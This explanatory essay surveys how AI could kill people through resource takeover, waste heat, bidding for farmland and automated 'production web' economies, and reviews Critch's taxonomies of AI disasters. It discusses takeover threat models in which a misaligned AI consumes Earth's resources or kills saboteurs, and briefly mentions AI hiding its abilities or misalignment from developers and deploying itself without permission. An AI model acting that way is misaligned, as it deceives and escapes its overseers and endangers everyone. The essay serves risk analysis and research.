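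By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their main prediction had become that an AI would kill everyone by consuming the world's resources. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, states that the most likely outcome of a rush to superintelligence is that the system consumes the Earth in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity as it does so. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

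### Land, sunlight, water and air

Case B shows how a system could starve people by taking land. The FAQ entry *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes other possibilities. A system might cover the Earth's surface with data centres, power plants and factories and scorch it with waste heat. It might capture all of the Sun's energy, or cool the Earth close to absolute zero so that computers would run more efficiently.

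The Sun is an obvious target. According to *On Eating the Sun*, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth and is only eight light minutes away. A system could surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors, and the Earth would then freeze. A gap in the swarm could let some light through, but this would be awkward to arrange, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the book's supplement. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap would not naturally stay in line with the Earth. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the Earth unless the system aimed it carefully.

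The same page suggests that a system might use the oceans as coolant and boil them off. Boiling all that water would take more than five million years' worth of humanity's current energy use, and anyone who depended on the climate would die long before the oceans were gone.

Changes to the air seem more likely to come early. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation could wreck the climate, and considers this more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. An AI system would not itself need oxygen or clean air. The RAND finding about greenhouse gases, described in the first section, suggests a fairly small chemical industry could do enough damage.

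### How much waste heat would it take?

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a speculative paper on the physics of AI growth, treats the rate of waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. Clean energy doesn't solve the problem, because a fusion reactor that emits no carbon still adds heat.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate when this heat would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable. They assume that the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, which gives:

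ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

- ΔT is the warming due to waste heat.
- T₀ is the average surface temperature without it, 288 kelvin (about 15°C).
- Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. It is about 0.04 watts today.
- S is the sunlight that arrives at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.
- A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.

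They consider three levels of warming. A rapid rise of 6 degrees might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At 12 degrees, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, which include humans. At about 42 degrees, the planet could start to lose its liquid water.

Waste heat would produce 12 degrees of warming if it equalled 17.7 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, because (1 + 12/288)⁴ is 1.177. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre, so the waste heat would have to be 42 watts per square metre, about 1,000 times today's level. The table gives the same calculation for all three levels, along with the time it would take to reach them from today's energy use. Two per cent is humanity's average growth rate in the industrial era. The faster rates illustrate what automated factories that build more factories might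 achieve.

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 500 | 315 | 65 | 9 |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 1,000 | 350 | 73 | 10 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 4,300 | 420 | 88 | 12 |

The timing depends little on which level of warming is lethal. Going from 6 degrees to 42 takes more than eight times as much heat, but only three more years if energy use doubles annually. Whether anyone survives depends more on the level, since some regions would still be habitable at 12 degrees, and at higher temperatures people could in principle live in cooled shelters if the system left them any energy. The equation leaves out feedbacks from the changing climate, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming.

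Solar panels on the ground produce much less extra heat, because they warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight that it would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels would have to cover about 40 per cent of the Earth's surface to cause 12 degrees of warming, but land covers less than 30 per cent. In case B, therefore, the loss of farmland would kill people long before the heat did. Waste heat is a danger mainly if the system uses nuclear power or brings in extra sunlight from space.

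### Would it cost much to spare people?

All of this may seem unnecessary for an AI that could use the whole solar system. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If keeping people alive takes so little energy, an AI might let them live even if it cared about them only very slightly.

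Christiano makes the most detailed case that an AI system would lose little by sparing people, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that a system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mainly slow the system down, since the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck their habitat. He estimates that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which is very little for a project that lasts billions of years.

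A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on many things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI systems' preferences to be messy too. There are many ways a system could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that could rule them all out.

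He also argues, more strangely, that a human civilisation that kept control of its AI could run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that spare people. Humans would gladly give up a billionth of a universe as the reward if it helped them survive. A system that has really won can't be sure it isn't in such a simulation, and it might spare people because doing so would take only a billionth of the universe.

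Christiano thinks an AI takeover has something like a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. But he thinks pure indifference is a less likely cause than a war between AI systems, a weak system's attempt to seize power, or preferences that conflict with human survival for some other reason, such as one for turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

Yudkowsky uses an analogy to answer the argument that a superintelligence could easily spare the Earth's sunlight. The French businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as the Earth's share of the sun's light. He could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't. Even if he gave $77 to random uses until he had nothing left, he would run out before making three billion gifts, and the money has far more than three billion possible uses. Yudkowsky also argues that people could trade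 with a superintelligence for the sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than it could produce itself.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones. You could easily keep one in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Likewise, a system would use 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power. The book itself adds that the system will start out on Earth, so the first matter and energy within its reach will be here, however large the solar system is. Leaving them alone would slow the system down while distant galaxies move permanently out of reach.

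The analogies don't work as replies to Christiano, because he doesn't claim that a completely indifferent system would spare anyone. Soares says his post is only about complete indifference, and that he hasn't thought much about other cases. He does give two reasons to doubt that slight concern will save people. First, he thinks making a system care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Second, he finds it moderately likely that a system will care slightly about *something* like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version instead of keeping the original humans. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might change it to suit themselves, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

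A 2023 parable by Soares, which the supplement reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, takes this idea to an extreme. In it, a system burns every human for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures satisfy a drive it picked up in training. The system has some concern for human things, but that concern is directed at the puppets rather than at people.

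Whether an AI system spares people can depend on both how much it values their survival and how much it must give up to spare them. Suppose it values human survival at a millionth of the value of its whole project. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of the project, as Christiano thinks it might, the system will spare them, because their survival is worth a thousand times more to it than what it gives up. Now suppose it is racing another AI system, and sparing people would cause a month's delay that adds one percentage point to the chance that it loses everything. It would then be giving up a hundredth of the project's value, which is 10,000 times what human survival is worth to it, so it would not spare them.

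In the numerical version of case B in the previous section, sparing people required this larger sacrifice, so a slight regard for them made no difference. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion is what a system that already controls the Sun would give up. A system that still has only the Earth could have to give up a much larger share, unless it is willing to wait. Christiano agrees that competition would change the outcome. A delay of a few days hardly reduces what all the AI systems together can eventually obtain, but it can greatly reduce one system's share. He considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

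Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has given very rough odds. He commented that if misaligned AI took over, there was a 50 per cent chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and that if it did, there was a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. That implies a one in three chance of extinction after such a takeover. He later lowered the 50 per cent to about 20, which reduces the chance of extinction to about 13 per cent if the two in three still holds.

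*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further and treats survival without power as the normal result of a takeover. But it says survival depends on some degree of alignment, which training on human writing might provide. Its analogy is that humans who came across a civilisation of intelligent octopuses probably wouldn't want to let it die out.

Both sides expect a completely indifferent system to kill people, and both accept that a system could spare them without giving up much. They disagree about whether training is likely to leave a system with some concern for people as they actually are.

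### From side effect to target

By stipulation, people's deaths in Case B do nothing for the project, but this may not remain true for long. Famine is slow, so people would have time to work out what was happening as harvests failed and stocks ran down, and some would cut cables, attack power lines or try to build a rival system. The system would then have a reason to kill people, as in the previous section's version with saboteurs.

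If a system indifferent to people predicted that they would resort to sabotage once food ran short, it might kill them before it built the first panel. It could also spare them by building in the desert from the start, if it expected a fight to use more resources than the desert plant.

How many people the system would kill on purpose also depends on how powerful it is. A very powerful system might repair the power lines faster than people could cut them, and so never have a reason to target anyone. A weaker one would have to treat the saboteurs as a threat, but it wouldn't necessarily have to kill everyone else. It might kill a few thousand people who knew how to reach the lines and let the other eight billion starve.

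## How could markets kill everyone if nobody intends it?

Cases A and B involve a single AI system strong enough to defeat all of humanity. In case C, no firm has to be that strong. Each could be an ordinary business that buys what it needs at the market price. The hard part is explaining why customers, owners and governments would let such businesses buy up the land that people need for food.

### The production web

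The production web, which Critch and Russell class as a diffusion of responsibility, begins with "management assistant" software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Another company adapts it to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and some people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire on.

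Critch and Russell summarise the process in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Competition hands control to machines. Firms automate to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated firms because those deals close faster too. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their prices and fail.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow the process down or stop it, and by how much.
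4. The automated firms form a closed loop in which they supply one another with everything they need. They then have no commercial reason to protect human life, because they need people neither as workers nor as customers.

Only a few industries are needed to supply one another without outside input. Critch and Russell list materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and logistics, and "precision manufacturing", but not farming. The precision manufacturers' robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity, and some 3D printers to start with.

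After the loop closes, the firms use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. The change is so gradual that nobody can say when it began. Auditors can't follow the firms' records, and even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs, so a shutdown could cause a famine. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

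Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had already told the story in several versions, all ending in human extinction. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in the first version and after them in another. Firms stop using banks in the first, while in a third the banks automate themselves. In the fastest version, which takes about two years, automated organisations build free houses and give cars and yachts to homeowners whose property has lost value, so that the homeowners won't demand regulation.

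Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Critch thinks competition to produce more is such a process, so closing or repairing one company would not change the outcome. He credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea, an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and gradually come to disregard human values.

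The story is vague about why the firms do harm. Their software learned its objectives by imitating human business leaders, and these objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. People might die because competition forces well-behaved systems to do harm, or because the systems had bad objectives to begin with. In Case C, the first explanation holds, since each firm's software does what its owner asked.

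### A machine economy and a human economy

Critch later named this process "industrial dehumanization" and came to consider it more likely to cause extinction than losing control of one of the first very capable AI systems. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) divides industries into two groups. The machine economy contains the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains those that serve people but not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship.

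Farms need tractors, fertiliser and electricity from the machine economy. But a mine needs farms only to feed its miners, so a fully automated mine would not need farms.

At present, the two economies are hard to separate, because people do most of the work and most of the buying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues report in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and that for over a century about 60 per cent of its output has gone to pay for labour. If machines replaced workers, labour's share would fall, and so would consumers' share of spending unless people got money in some other way.

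People could still be better off with a much smaller share of output. If their consumption fell from 70 per cent of output to 1 per cent while output grew a hundredfold, they would consume about 40 per cent more than they do now. They would be in danger if they had to compete with machine firms for something whose supply doesn't grow with output, most clearly land.

### Does comparative advantage protect people?

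A standard reply from economics is that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade whenever they differ in what they give up to produce something.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 parts or clean 20 filters, and a person can design one part or clean two filters. The machine is faster at both jobs, but it gives up five parts for each filter it cleans, while the person gives up only half a part. If a firm pays her the value of three parts per filter, it saves the value of two parts per filter compared with using the machine, and she earns the value of six parts an hour when she could have designed only one.

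This guarantees that both sides gain, but it doesn't guarantee her a living wage. The calculation doesn't include how much food six parts will buy. She is better off than she would be without trade, but without trade a person who owns no land would starve.

The firm would never pay her more than five parts per filter, because above that price the machine is cheaper. This limit can fall if the firm can buy a second machine cheaply, since it then no longer has to take the first one off design work to clean filters. In the long run, she can't earn more than it costs to build and run enough machinery to do her job. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise expect people to find work only while they can compete with machines on price, and they think people will eventually lose that competition.

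Employing people also has costs that the principle leaves out. If her work is worth $10 a day and supervising her costs $12, no firm will hire her at any wage. Similarly, after tractors and lorries arrived, horses could still do some jobs, but for most horses the work no longer paid for their feed.

Wages might rise for years before any of this happened. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple simulation in which wages grow as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages can grow at first because better machines can make people more productive at the tasks that still need them. High wages during the transition would therefore not show that people were safe.

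### Bidding for farmland

To see how a person could gain from trade and still starve, suppose a machine that can do her job costs $3,650 a year. Competition then limits her wage to $3,650, or $10 a day. She needs 0.2 hectares of land to grow her food. If land rents for $1,000 per hectare a year, she pays $200, which she can easily afford.

Now suppose machine firms bid $50,000 per hectare. The same land then costs $10,000, nearly three times what she earns. Her whole wage would rent only enough land to grow 37 per cent of her food. Once the rent exceeds $18,250 per hectare, she can't feed herself, even if she spends nothing on seed or housing. Her wage has not changed, and she still gains from every hour she sells.

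A firm could have a good reason to bid this much. A hectare of solar panels might produce 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If the panels cost $30,000 a year and the electricity is worth $80 per megawatt-hour, the firm has $50,000 left over for rent. Solar companies don't pay this much for ordinary farmland today, because they can build on cheaper land.

If each person needs 0.2 hectares of farmland, eight billion people need 1.6 billion hectares, about 12 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Machine firms would probably have to use up much of the other land before they bid this much for farmland everywhere, although they might want some farmland sooner for its fresh water. Case C therefore seems to require an enormous machine economy, and people would have advance warning of it.

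### Owners, taxes and laws

The result changes if the same person owns property or the law limits what machine firms can buy.

| Her situation | Income | Cost of 0.2 hectares | Can she afford the land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only, rent of $1,000 per hectare | $3,650 | $200 | Yes |
| Wages only, rent of $50,000 | $3,650 | $10,000 | No |
| Also owns 0.2 hectares, rent of $50,000 | $13,650 if she lets it | $10,000 | Yes |
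| Also gets $6,350 from shares or the state, rent of $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Only just |
| Wages only, law reserves farmland for food | $3,650 | Perhaps $200 | Yes |

If she owns the land, a rent increase adds as much to her income as to the cost of her food, and she can always ignore the market and grow her own food. But she could still lose the land. If investors expect a 5 per cent return, land that rents for $50,000 per hectare sells for $1 million, so her plot is worth $200,000. A 2 per cent property tax would be $4,000 a year, which is more than her wage. She might have to rent out part of the plot to pay the tax, or sell it all to pay a medical bill.

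Shares would help as long as their value kept pace with the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is England's landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not go hungry, though. The more serious problem is that many people have no land or shares.

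Governments could make up the difference. Paying $6,350 a year to eight billion people would take about $51 trillion, nearly half of what the world economy now produces. But an economy whose firms could pay $50,000 for every hectare of farmland would be much larger than today's. If it were 100 times larger, the payments would take less than half a per cent of its output. A 64 per cent tax on farmland rent would also raise the whole amount.

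So even at these rents, people with no property would starve only if they also had no political power. Some economists worry that they would have none. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) consider the possibility that AI multiplies so fast that people can't afford basic necessities and are too weak to defend their property rights.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why governments might not step in. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly because these systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

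A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and reasonably loyal. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, the government would lose this incentive. It would also have less to fear from protests, because AI surveillance could detect unrest early and machines would be less likely than soldiers to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens.

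On this view, transfers solve one problem but make recipients dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

The comparison with oil states also gives some hope. Several of them allow their citizens little political power but still feed them, often generously. That may be because their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, or because feeding people is cheap for a rich state. The second reason would still apply in an automated economy.

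Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. One cause would be the bidding for land, energy and raw materials in case C. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains people need, because human customers account for too little of their sales. A person could then have unlimited virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs but be unable to buy food.

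The shift to automation could also reinforce itself. Firms that profit from it can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Employers pay taxes and social security contributions for human workers, and have to meet safety standards and minimum wages, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. If people expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

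Voting might not protect people if machines can vote too. In a story by Critch and Tsimerman, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and pledge to give their earnings to charity. They become the main producers and consumers of goods, and humans become a minority of voters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. That is a substantial assumption if the process involves mass unemployment and hunger. Riots or the collapse of a few governments could stop the production of advanced chips, which would stall automation before the loop closed.

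Kulveit and colleagues give less attention to the last step, from powerlessness to extinction, than to the earlier steps. They say extinction is plausible because the loss of power would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. But people need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish.

### Are unemployment and extinction the same problem?

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that the two are usually one problem, though people tend to treat unemployment as a realistic worry and extinction as a separate, stranger one. People get what they want by earning wages, but also by investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace finds it implausible that people will still do well at strategy and persuasion if AI systems are so capable that nobody will employ a person.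 Unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power.

She regards an AI system exterminating humanity as an unusual case of a more capable agent getting its way. AI systems with their own goals could also "win out in a trillion small familiar ways", by earning more, investing better and arguing more persuasively than people.

Grace accepts that either problem can occur without the other. If people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be terrible but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. An AI that cared about people could leave them unemployed but well looked after, and an extremely capable system could kill everyone while they still had jobs.

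Her argument assumes that AI systems pursue goals of their own, so the money and influence people lose go to those systems. In case C, the software works for its owners, and the money goes to them. Unemployment would then transfer power from workers to owners, and some humans would remain very powerful. This could be disastrous for everyone else, but it is a weaker reason to expect extinction.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a path from unemployment to hunger, in which workers lose their jobs to AI and can't afford what they need to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a roughly 33 per cent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 per cent chance within a century. Even if that is right, people earning less than subsistence would starve only if they had no other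 support.

### Can machines pay for more machines?

A closed loop of firms also needs money to expand. Some of that money now comes from workers' savings, which banks and pension funds invest. If automation cut wages quickly enough, it could destroy a source of its own funding and stall.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this stops being a problem. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income alone can pay for continued automation. In simplified notation, the condition is:

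s₁K + s₂A ≥ I

- K is the income from physical capital, such as factories.
- A is the income from "artificial labour", meaning AI systems and robots that do work people would otherwise do.
- s₁ and s₂ are the shares of these incomes that their owners save.
- I is the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep automating.

Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of machines earn 40. The owners save 30 per cent of their income, or 12. If continued automation requires an investment of 15, the other 3 has to come from workers. Now suppose further automation raises the owners' income to 76 but lowers total output to 95. The owners now save almost 23, so they could pay for all the investment themselves even if it had risen to 20. This illustrates one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that owners can become better able to fund automation from their own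 savings even while automation shrinks the economy.

Breakaway doesn't have to impoverish workers. In the model, more artificial labour reduces workers' total income if it substitutes closely enough for human labour, and otherwise raises their income. When automation is nearly complete, total labour income can fall because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs rises.

This model gives some support to the fourth step of the production web, because it describes an economy that no longer needs workers' savings. But the machines' owners receive the income in the model. If those owners are people, businesses in such an economy can still have good reason to sell them food.

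Growiec and Prettner come closer to the production web's second step. They argue that firms would hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that did, and that a takeover doesn't require the AI to be hostile or conscious. But they expect one AI system to dominate the others, so their model of extinction has a single decision-maker, as in cases A and B.

### Would loyal AI systems warn their owners?

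Paul Christiano raised the most searching objections to the production web in the comments on Critch's 2021 post. He asked why shareholders would starve if each firm's AI did what they wanted. A firm loyal to its shareholders could automate fully, trade with the other automated firms, make as much money as any competitor, and spend some of it on food and clean air for them. At the very least, its automated chief executive could warn the board that everyone was heading for disaster. Christiano concluded that the systems in the scenario are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

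Critch replied that the boards themselves would weaken their control. In his scenario, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly at first. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board goes ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may even discourage.

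He also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfect. A system with a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each decision right has practically no chance of getting all of a million independent decisions right.

Christiano was not persuaded. He sees a system that keeps its owners happy while knowingly doing things that will kill them as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The dispute is partly about words, since both of them think the boards get something they don't want. But they also disagree about how much a firm loses by looking after people, which affects whether competition would force firms to stop doing so.

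Christiano thinks the loss is tiny. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while you reinvest 95 per cent and live on the rest. He estimated that your share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is about 31 per cent. Either way, you would be thousands of times richer than when you started.

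The supply of land doesn't grow 10,000-fold, so being thousands of times richer doesn't mean you can buy thousands of times more of it. How much you can buy depends more on your share of all wealth. Someone who started with plenty should still be able to buy enough farmland if their share falls by a third or a half, but someone who started with nothing has no share to buy it with.

Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring their interests could be a real advantage early on. He imagined a group within one country that puts business efficiency above human values. Its companies pull ahead, and other countries copy them or invest in them to keep up. Christiano asked why this group would pull ahead of people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future, and he did not think Critch's examples showed that it would.

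Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments would intervene. Powerful states already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. A handful of them are strong enough to force a slowdown, so few parties would have to agree. Reasonably honest AI advisers would tell political leaders that the leaders themselves were going to die. Shulman thought such honesty would remove most of the risk, but allowed that the balance could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

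His argument seems strong against extinction but weaker against a famine that kills only people without property. The owners of machine firms could afford food at almost any price, because their income would come from high rents and profits. Their advisers could honestly tell them that they would survive. Loyal AI and open markets might therefore lead to billions of people starving while the owners and their families survive.

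Damage to the air or the climate is different, because it would reach the owners too. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, which harms them even as their investment gains value. If every system is loyal, case C probably ends in extinction only if there is pollution of this kind as well as high land prices. Shulman's warning would then apply, since the leaders would be among the victims.

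### People who would accept replacement

Critch's 2024 essay contains an answer to both objections. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to "gradually and willfully tolerate the dehumanization of the global economy", and to gain power by doing so until they too are dead. He calls their attitude "successionism", meaning that they foresee machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes and accept it.

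He lists a wide range of motives. Some people care more about their own goals or group than about humanity, and expect to die someday anyway. Others think only about the near future, or believe humanity deserves to be punished for harming the environment. Some would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, out of love for an artificial partner, or because they regard AI systems as humanity's children.

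If people who don't mind human extinction own automated firms, loyal AI doesn't help. The systems obey their owners, and warning the owners makes no difference because they already know what will happen. Some of them also accept their own deaths, so the process may continue even when it threatens them. Everyone could therefore die even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The evidence for successionism is thin. Critch says he has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and his impression from those conversations is that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would be comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Someone who says humanity should make way for AI may not act on that view when people start to go hungry. One reader of the essay replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's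 economic and political power. That reader thought the harder problem would be agreeing that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both.

Successionism also reintroduces human intent into a process that was supposed to have none. Most customers, workers and shareholders would still not want anyone to die, but the minority Critch describes would know what they were contributing to. Those who want to punish humanity would intend the deaths. For the selfish and the short-sighted, the deaths would be a side effect, as they are for the man in Ashton's example who bombs his own plane for the insurance. An owner who wants intelligent machines to inherit the Earth is harder to classify. If he would be just as happy for people to live alongside the machines, human deaths are a side effect for him too. If he thinks people must die first, he intends their deaths.

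## How do the two taxonomies built on intent sort these routes?

Andrew Critch, who came up with the production web, co-wrote two taxonomies that sort AI disasters by intent. Critch and Russell sort them by whether the people who create an AI technology form a single group, what those people expect and whether they want to hurt anyone. Critch and Tsimerman sort them by who means to kill, which can include the AI system itself. As a result, Critch and Russell separate the market famine of case C from the two cases with a single AI system, while Critch and Tsimerman separate the killing in case A from the two famines.

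### A forerunner from 2020

The method goes back to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on research priorities. The report considers how humanity could make the mistake of deploying AI that it can't survive. It focuses on "prepotent" AI, which roughly means AI that transforms the whole world and is impossible or very difficult for people to switch off. Such AI need not be as intelligent as a person.

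They classify each disaster by who developed the technology, what the developers realised about it, and how it was released. If no single team was mainly responsible for the technology, the class is uncoordinated development. If one team was, the class depends first on whether the team realised that the system would be prepotent, and then on whether it realised that the system was misaligned. If the team realised both, the remaining distinction is whether it deployed the system voluntarily. It may instead have released the system by accident or lost it to someone else, such as hackers.

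In Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, one group runs an AI system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds it and becomes prepotent. Neither group is solely responsible, just as no single country is responsible for the world's carbon emissions. Critch and Krueger put a machine economy that can grow without people in the same class, because no human decision-maker would be responsible for the whole of it.

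An AI system's own aims matter here mainly through their effect on the developers. A system might hide its abilities or its misalignment from them. It might also acquire the goal of being deployed and find a way to deploy itself without permission. Critch and Krueger list this escape alongside theft by hackers and seizure by an army.

The earlier taxonomy lists three motives for voluntary deployment. Indifferent people pursue some other goal and accept extinction as a side effect. Malicious people, such as terrorists, hope to control the system and threaten their enemies with it. Confused people would not normally ignore human welfare, but bad moral arguments, possibly from an AI system, have persuaded them to. The 2023 taxonomy puts indifference and malice in separate classes and omits confusion.

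Critch may have started with coordination because he thought it was where things were most likely to go wrong. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, the host says Critch sees externalities between many competing AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk.

### What the creators expected and wanted

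Critch and Russell start from any harm that AI does on the scale of a whole society, of which extinction is the most extreme example. They then ask up to five questions:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
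3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real example of diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. The examples of the next three types are fictional:

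- Bigger than expected: a social media company generates artificial hate speech to help it build a filter. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using its more inventive insults.
- Worse than expected: governments use AI software to mediate their negotiations. It learns to please officials by settling short-term disputes, while the agreements become so complex that the governments depend on it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.
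- Willful indifference: a company's automated testing discovers that it gains users by making them cause problems for one another that only its own products can solve. Some employees object, but an outside auditor can't make sense of the system, and the company carries on.

Critch and Russell tell no stories about weaponization. They think it is enough to imagine a criminal altering a delivery drone to carry explosives, and they warn that drone warfare by states is not far from allowing mass killing.

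These types resemble the grades of fault in criminal law. When an impact is bigger or worse than expected, the creators made a mistake that may or may not have been negligent. Weaponization requires purpose. Willful indifference covers both knowledge and recklessness, since it includes creators who were practically certain of the harm and creators who saw only a substantial risk of it.

That makes willful indifference a large class. A chief executive who signed the Statement on AI Risk could hardly claim, after their company's system caused a catastrophe, that they had never thought of the danger. They might say that they had worried about AI in general but thought their own system was safe. If that defence failed, even a company that had spent billions on safety would be in the same class as the one that ignored its employees' complaints. Critch and Russell mean the class for creators who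 don't care about the moral consequences of their work, but the question that leads to it is about what the creators expected.

The order of the questions also affects how a disaster is classified. Suppose someone builds an AI system to kill a business rival, and it goes on to kill everyone. He expected no major impact on society, so the disaster counts as "bigger than expected", like the leak of hate speech, before the question about intent is asked.

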